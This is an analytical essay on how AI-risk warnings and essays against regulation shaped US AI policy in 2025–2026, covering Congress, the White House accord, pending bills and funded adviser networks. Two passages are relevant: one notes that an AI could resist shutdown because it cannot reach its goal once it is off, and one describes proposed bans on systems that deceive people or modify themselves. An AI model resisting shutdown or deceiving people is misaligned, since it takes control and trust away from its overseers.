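Sam Altman's reply also supports an earlier origin. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Altman agreed with Amodei, promised the same access for evaluators, and wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks that summer. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya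 Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive, though Nadella wanted to be sure that a handful of companies would not end up in control. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman had accepted one of the three steps, the one a company can take alone.

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objected to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to go public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

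### Warnings that spread less

People more senior than Coxon had already made the same claim. Lichtenberg collected the view counts of earlier resignation posts. Other works on the same theme appeared in the year before September 2026.

| Warning | Form | Author worked in a leading AI company | After the Hugging Face break-in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Interview on leaving Google | Yes | No | A reference point for years |
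| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Resignation post, OpenAI | Yes | No | 6.1 million views |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Book | No | No | Sales jumped after Coxon's post |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Essay by Amodei | Yes | No | A summary on X had 3 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Resignation post, Anthropic | Yes | No | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
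| *The AI Doc*, March 2026 | Documentary film | No | No | Mixed reception |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Open letter | Yes | Yes | Over 1,100 signatures |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Seven posts | Yes | Yes | 169 million views by 13 September |

Inside knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Hinton had far higher standing than Coxon, whom Axios called a "low-level" employee, and Leike had run OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. It also wasn't new for someone still in the industry to estimate the chance of disaster. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

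Brevity helped, but Leike and Sharma were brief as well. Amodei's January essay ran to 20,000 words, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), and far fewer people will read that than seven posts. The 3 million views were of someone else's summary, which Mowshowitz dismissed as slop in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the essay itself told readers to take the danger seriously, but not so seriously that they called for sacrifices. In June Amodei tried again with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which opens by comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

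Plain wording seems to have mattered more than length. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about management. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several causes. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by 2030, which readers can understand without any background.

Most commentators prefer timing as the explanation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face attack and a run of striking results from new models had since dried out. Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres, which most Americans came to oppose in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned.

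The July letter is a problem for this account. Its signatories were insiders, some of them very senior, and they wrote after the break-in and the turn against data centres. Yet their letter did not lead parents to approach a congressman at a school match, as Coxon's post did. Perhaps people needed August to absorb the details of the attack. The letter was also written like a policy paper, asking for tools to pace development, and with a thousand signatories it offered no single person to interview.

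Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN the day Coxon's post went up, early enough that the interview could have helped it spread. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel discussed the subject later that week. But Sharma had a television segment too, so television alone can't explain the spread of Coxon's post either.

Lambert reports that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal for the launch, and suspects that he also told advocacy groups in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which may have been a coincidence. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called the affair a coordinated media operation. Coxon replied that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies, but that nobody could manufacture a response like this one. He has a good point, because preparation can get a warning to a first audience, but many well-prepared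 warnings spread no further. *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director, Daniel Roher, and a film's publicity behind it, but Roher said that he had expected a bigger impact.

Luck may be part of the reason the post spread so widely. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and each repetition makes another more likely. A cascade can start because an account with many followers happened to share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If luck did play a part, a post with the same wording on another day might have reached only a million people.

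Only one of the eight warnings spread on this scale, and eight cases are too few to establish why. Four yes-or-no explanations (insider status, timing, brevity and television) already make sixteen possible combinations. None of the four is a complete explanation, since each was also present in a warning that spread much less. A combination of plain wording, confirmation by colleagues and a summer of real incidents fits best, with an unknown amount of chance.

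### Congress in the first two weeks

On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and a loud advocate of beating China, said on television, "This is scary stuff." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

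Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman the same day to announce an investigation, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent a letter of his own. Both letters were about the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon did not influence that choice of subject but may have influenced the timing. House Democrats were already privately discussing the select committee that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed that week, and Lieu used the occasion to promote his existing kill-switch bill. This is how Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs behave, with proposals ready before the public is interested.

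The better evidence of influence is about how much attention the issue received. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who has introduced AI bills, was watching his daughter play field hockey on 10 September when two parents asked him what was going on. Other people sent him the Wall Street Journal article with a swear word attached. He already believed AI was dangerous, but now constituents were asking him about it. Agenda-setting theory describes how issues move in this way from the news to voters to officials, though it is rare to see it happen so directly. However, this is one congressman's recollection, and he had reason to welcome the pressure.

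Some members resisted. Moran, the co-author of the kill-switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same member supported a select committee because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI. Cruz wanted guardrails but also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had worked with non-profits that give to liberal causes.

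The House had four more days in session before the election on 3 November, which left little time for a quick decision. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use those days for a narrow bill on data centres. On 13 September he rejected an emergency session, telling CNN that if Congress raced to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he preferred to have members sit down with the companies' executives. On 14 September the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Bernie Sanders had already invited them to a private one.

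On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the most drastic proposal. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, deceiving people or modifying themselves. Sanders had cited Coxon's warning when he promised the bill, but the plan may have predated it. Two weeks is a short time to design a government department, and Axios listed a ban on superintelligence among the ideas he had already put forward. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, credited the two men but asked for "a more measured approach". Sanders wanted the subject raised in the campaign,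 saying "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", as quoted in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

### The president's refusals and the accord

On 10 September, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that his concern was losing to China. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said whoever won superintelligence would win.

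Some of his officials saw a need to do more about safety but did not want to cross him, former officials told Sanger and Volz. Michael Garcia, who had left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, described technology executives phoning the president to complain about a possible policy, which the administration then changed or dropped. Officials who believe a warning may therefore still not act on it.

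On 29 September, however, Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as mostly a set of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, that did not rule out later regulation. Trump spoke of "self-policing", which Karpf had warned about.

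The accord probably would not have come that month without the alarm, which had put the companies and the White House under pressure to show they were doing something. This doesn't mean that any text persuaded Trump, who was repeating his old position a week before he signed. Outside auditing resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, a step he and Altman had already promised. The administration also tended to use voluntary schemes. For example, an order Trump signed early in the summer had set up a 30-day safety review to which companies could submit new models if they wished.

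### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weak evidence of a mandate to act on extinction risk, because the question combined the two subjects and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

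On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. It moved further than any other bill that autumn. By early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models.

Attention to the danger continued after the election. In late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had again demanded a pause. In the first week of December the group Irreplaceable started a seven-figure advertising and lobbying campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have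 joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus is meant to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system fails.

It had to compete with a scandal for attention. Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the hearings that followed were about spies and chip exports. Some incoming committee chairs have also lobbied against the select committee, to protect their own jurisdiction rather than because of its subject.

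In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and set out principles for legislation. His most specific recommendation was a speed limit, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic would start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model from November to January and, in October, accepted outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The September essay therefore changed what at least one company did, though that company was Amodei's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei still opened by asserting, without argument, that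 all would be well if everyone did their jobs.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced models that were in circulation by then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act is a revision of the June bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan, and Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
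- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim thinks this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

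The bipartisan bill on catastrophic risks that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spoke of in September is not among them.

The June version of the FRONTIER Act already included audits, incident reports and emergency powers, so those did not come from the September writings. Unlike the June bill, the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is close to Amodei's call for limits on the rate of progress, and would place evaluators inside the companies, as he proposes. This combination is the closest this episode comes to a distinctive idea moving from a text into a bill. Coxon can claim less credit for it than Amodei or the employees who wrote about pacing in July. The idea for the evaluators may also have come from bank regulators, who have long placed supervisors inside banks, a precedent Amodei himself cites.

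Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Trump would have to sign it first, and the Democrats do not have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

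## Essays against alarm and their readers in government

Until the autumn of 2026, writers who argued against slowing AI down got most of what they wanted from Washington. President Trump's advisers included David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. This shows that the government agreed with these writers, but not that any essay had persuaded it. The same four questions apply to these writers' texts as to the warnings.

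### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he argued, only technology can keep growth going. He thought free markets were the best way to produce that technology, and that AI would speed up everything else because intelligence helps with every problem. He concluded that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics and risk management among the names of what he called a sixty-year "demoralization campaign".

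Andreessen's claim about murder counts the lives AI might save but not those it might take. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. His claim therefore holds only if the risk is practically zero, and the manifesto gives no argument that it is. He had given one four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI is not a living thing shaped by evolution to fight for survival. People who fear AI reply that it would not need a survival instinct to resist being shut down, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

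Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as largely an attack on Andreessen's ideological opponents. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that people had shared it widely but that he went too far near the end.

Andreessen already had access to politicians when he posted the manifesto. The next day, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to his views and would host him as a star guest at an AI forum the following week. The forums led to a Senate "roadmap" in May 2024, which called for at least $32 billion a year in public money for non-military AI research. A national commission had proposed that sum three years earlier, so it did not come from the manifesto.

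The official statement closest to these essays came from Vice-President Vance, who warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). The report mentions no essay, and Vance had been a venture capitalist, so he could have heard the same opinion from almost any of his former colleagues.

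### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject the alarm, but they don't share Andreessen's hostility to policies on risk. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. The essay is over 15,000 words long and came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. It disputes both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as "akin to a separate species", a phrase that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted.

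Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate stages that proceed at different speeds. A language model is an invention and a code editor built on it is a product, but firms have to change how they work before they gain much from either. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", in a passage Stephens quotes on his blog.

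To deal with catastrophic risks, they prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful models. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage from failures and recover from them. For example, a request for a model to write a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a filter on the recipient's side may be a better defence. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. An official who took their advice could spend a good deal on AI safety, whereas one who took Andreessen's would regard much of that spending as a mistake.

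The argument that adoption takes time is weakest where AI companies use their own models to build better ones, because no hospital or law firm has to adopt anything for that to happen. This is why the company in *AI 2027* concentrates on automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI research depends on lessons from the outside world, which arrive slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain why people share it but is not evidence that it is wrong.

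The essay has reached people who work on policy. The World Bank's website has slides from a talk that Narayanan based on it, and Aalborg University in Denmark assigns it to students with a note on what it would mean for Danish regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, thought the title could become a catchphrase for "policy wonks", though one that people would misinterpret. But no official of Vance's rank seems to have said publicly that they had read it. A minister could call AI "a normal technology" knowing only the title, so the phrase alone would be weak evidence of the essay's influence.

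### A newsletter writer in the White House

Dean Ball, who criticised the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, later helped write government policy. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he spent ten years at think tanks, then quit his job to write about AI and started the newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2024. In April 2025, he announced in Hyperdimensional's *Take Off* that he was joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. By then he had published 75 essays in 16 months and had a little over 7,500 readers, far fewer than Coxon's post had.

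Ball only partly opposes the warnings. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he called himself a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still had concerns about the future. He thinks superintelligence is likely within 20 years, and objects mainly to regulating too early and getting stuck with bad rules.

Dean Ball's newsletter probably helped him get his job as an AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). FedScoop's *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* quoted his blog when it reported the appointment. He also had useful acquaintances, including a scholar he interviewed on the Understanding AI podcast soon after the 2024 election and introduced as "quite plugged in" to Republican politics. Ball told Lawfare that when the White House approached him, it said the job would mostly be to lead the drafting of the AI Action Plan.

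People disagree about who wrote the plan. Its official authors are Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, as Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing it. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview after leaving, Ball said that he "held the pen" for most of the process. This gave him real power, because the drafter decided between agencies' conflicting requests for changes. Until the last minute, he also showed each agency only the passages that concerned it.

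He said he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined the White House, and that people have to arrive with their ideas "fully baked" because nobody there has time to develop new ones. MeriTalk reports that he started in mid-April, and by his account the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the final version by late April. Either he brought much of the plan with him, or colleagues had already started it.

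His earlier writing overlaps with the plan, but mostly on points that other people also supported. According to From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, Ball had helped draft a federal bill to override, or pre-empt, state legislation like SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the plan endorsed "a more limited version" of pre-emption. The plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. The large technology companies also wanted pre-emption, and the House had already voted in May for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

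In Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do*, Ball wanted to replace the government's AI Risk Management Framework. He feared that if courts and states treated this voluntary guide as law, anyone could sue an AI developer for almost anything. The AI Action Plan kept the framework but removed its references to diversity, climate change and misinformation, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* explains. The reasons for this change were much closer to Trump's objections than to Ball's. Ball also asked for new guidance on how federal agencies use AI. Trump had ordered that guidance in January, and his budget office issued it in early April, before Ball arrived.

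Ball's most distinctive idea is missing from the plan. In an essay he finished just before he took the job, he proposed letting AI developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits. Congress would have had to pass a law for that, and the plan was limited to steps agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets.

The plan also took ideas from people who worry about catastrophe. It required federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. According to Johns Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, this was one of the main recommendations of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric".

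Ball had more influence over the plan's details than over its direction, which Trump had set in his January order, almost three months before Ball started work.

### Warnings and self-interest

Opponents of regulation often say that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. One version of this charge is regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules that hurt their smaller rivals. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion, but half that of a start-up with $10 million. The other version is that the warnings are marketing, as Gary Marcus said of *AI 2027*.

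Andreessen made the regulatory-capture argument in June 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen cast sincere AI-safety campaigners as the Baptists and company leaders who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers.

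Sacks made the same charge from inside the government in October 2025, in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* compared people today to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light, we find real creatures. Clark wrote that he was deeply afraid as well as optimistic. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

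A week later Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had praised the AI Action Plan and agreed with the administration on much else. He pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, since a company trying to crush small rivals would not normally support a law that exempts them. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was disinterested, because Anthropic already published much of what the law required and could comply with little extra effort.

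Ball has made a narrower complaint. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, he warned that anti-competitive moves presented as safety measures would undermine the case for companies to coordinate on a slowdown. He gave the example of Anthropic degrading some of its Fable model's output. He was about to join OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, where he would lead a policy team from 6 July, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*

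Critics of the administration accuse its side of self-interest too. Two directors of the AI Now Institute said that "Big Tech interests" had written the Action Plan, according to *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*. Sacks and Andreessen have both invested in technology companies that stand to gain from light regulation, so their reassurances deserve as much suspicion as Amodei's warnings.

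Actions that a self-interested person would be unlikely to take are better evidence of sincerity. Shane Legg gave his 2011 warning when DeepMind was barely a year old and had nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his equity. Internal emails that matched a company's public warnings would be stronger evidence still, because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. A company's support for a slowdown is harder to interpret, because a slowdown costs the leading company sales but may also preserve its lead. For Andreessen, the equivalent test would be whether he ever supported faster AI development when it would hurt his own investments.

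None of this can show whether AI is dangerous. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, and there are still burglars.

### Access and money

Quality poorly explains which texts officials used. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is much more carefully argued than Andreessen's manifesto, yet the administration's policy was closer to the manifesto. Format explains a little more, because a weekly newsletter is more useful than one long essay to someone hiring a drafter. Ball's gave officials 75 chances to see how he thought about practical questions.

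Access to sympathetic officials is the explanation that fits best. Andreessen already had it, and Ball gained it by taking a government job, much as Ian Hogarth did in Britain. But officials tend to give access to people they already agree with, so access may better explain whose ideas they used than why they held their views. A text can also be read without such access. Vance read *AI 2027*, which had no obvious allies in the White House, but he did not adopt its conclusions.

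Money is a rival explanation, partly because it buys access. In March 2026, Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* reported that Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. Both back Leading the Future, a political committee that said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of advanced models. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

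This money cannot explain the Action Plan, which came out a month before Leading the Future started in August 2025, but earlier support for Trump might. Sacks held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in 2024, as Goldman reports, and Andreessen endorsed him that July. After the election, Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida estate. It is impossible to say how much of his influence there came from his money, his arguments or his company.

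Andreessen's firm, the large technology companies, Ball and the president all supported federal pre-emption of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. When Ball returned to The Cognitive Revolution almost a year later, Congress had still not passed pre-emption, and California, New York and Illinois were all going ahead with their own rules.

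## How texts travel through small expert networks

Donors who want to influence AI policy can also pay the salaries of people who advise legislators. Such advisers matter especially for long texts, because a senator is unlikely to read a book-length essay but may rely on an aide who has. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. A text that only those people read could still affect a government if some of them brief or work for officials.

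### From a draft to a senator

An essay's first readers are usually other specialists, who comment on drafts, as they did with *AI 2027*, or argue about the finished text on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They can catch mistakes, but they are less likely to notice assumptions that everyone in the group shares.

Newsletters and podcasts then take the argument to people who follow policy but not AI research. Kasten, who blogs as davekasten, gives an example from finance. Patrick McKenzie wrote 25,000 words about cryptocurrency and bank account closures for his paid newsletter, Bits About Money, and told subscribers he had reliable word that the essay was going around the most senior offices in Washington. This is hearsay, and Vance's own statement that he had read *AI 2027* is firmer evidence that officials read such writing.

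The best-documented example of the next steps is a detailed plan for the government to license advanced AI, which few people outside Washington saw. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, was circulating it in April 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) quotes an email in which he said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, so a study of published essays alone would have missed it. RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final.

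Aides can also attend meetings that are closed to outsiders. That September the Senate held an AI forum closed to journalists and the public. Photographs show at least two fellows there, temporary staff funded by a non-profit. They worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

The last step is the principal, the person the aides work for. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. Around that time, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI. Alstott's plan may have contributed to their proposal, but Sam Altman had also urged Congress to require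 licences, so the similarity is weak evidence of Alstott's influence.

Ian Hogarth and Dean Ball shortened this route by taking government jobs themselves.

### The case for long essays

Kasten and his co-authors published their 80-page essay, *A Narrow Path*, because they thought too many proposals were scattered across private documents, think-tank reports and forum posts. They also wanted a plan "on the shelf" for governments to use later. Kingdon thought most proposals wait this way until an opportunity arises.

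Kasten explains the return of the long essay with the video game term "meta", which means the set of strategies that works best given the current rules and what other players are doing. He thinks the memo of one or two pages, which Washington has traditionally recommended, no longer works well because it is too short to be persuasive and too long to post on social media. Officials use social media on their phones like everyone else, and he expected the incoming Trump administration to be unusually attentive to what people posted online. The young policy staff he knows read long newsletters and listen to podcasts that last for hours, and he expects them to keep these habits as they are promoted. He also expects individual experts to gain prestige and institutions that publish only a collective view to lose it.

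His evidence is what he has seen and heard in Washington, and he had just spent months on a long essay. An advocate who held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 got a different impression. The advocate recalls that staffers kept asking for draft legislation, preferably a short version, and that a one-page summary would have helped from the start.

The accounts are compatible if the two formats have different readers. A long essay can persuade the people who will later explain its argument to others, and those people then need something short to hand over. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British legislators for the campaign group ControlAI, quotes one sentence of the 80-page essay *A Narrow Path* in her guidance on how to talk to them. It is about the need for engineers in every high-risk field to be able to predict and control what they build, and she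 pairs it with examples about bridges, medicines and aircraft.

### The fellows and their funders

The two fellows in the photographs were part of a larger programme. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that the foundation had effectively created in 2022. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

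Todd Young, the third senator in Schumer's group, also had a Horizon fellow, though his office said the fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the research these offices were likely to consult.

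| Recipient | Grant | When |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| RAND, for work on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
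| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |

These six grants total roughly $120 million, and the fellows received about 2.5 per cent of that. The foundation also had close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. The foundation's former chief executive is married to Anthropic's president.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench the few companies that could cope with them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress might pay attention to AI only once and waste that chance on the wrong problem. Tim Stretton,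 of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to draft laws on subjects in which their funders had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. Levine added that rules for the most capable models would burden large companies and spare start-ups. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme served no particular policy goal and did not ask applicants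 whether they believed in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document which said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and that it valued ideological diversity.

Politico established who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but it did not identify a clause a fellow had written or a senator whose position had changed. The offices that commented said elected members or senior staff made the decisions. Offices already interested in AI are also more likely to want a fellow who understands it, so offices with fellows would produce more AI bills even if the fellows had no influence. A fairer test would compare offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one and did not get one.

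People in the network disagreed about licences. Jack Clark, of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". But fellows can have influence without agreeing on a bill. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff with technical knowledge. In an office with one such person, that person largely decides which texts the others take seriously.

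Groups that wanted Congress to focus on present harms had started building their own network, and Senator Cory Booker attended a briefing they held in September 2023. Raji thought they had far less money and were much less organised. The imbalance seems to have persisted in research as well. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) quotes an expert's impression that at conferences meant for both camps, "the safety groups have money and presence".

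### How the community sustains itself

Funding doesn't fully explain why people join such a network or stay in it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how its members recruit one another and produce knowledge. They describe several overlapping groups as one "AI safety epistemic community", extending Haas's idea of an expert network that officials rely on. These groups include effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

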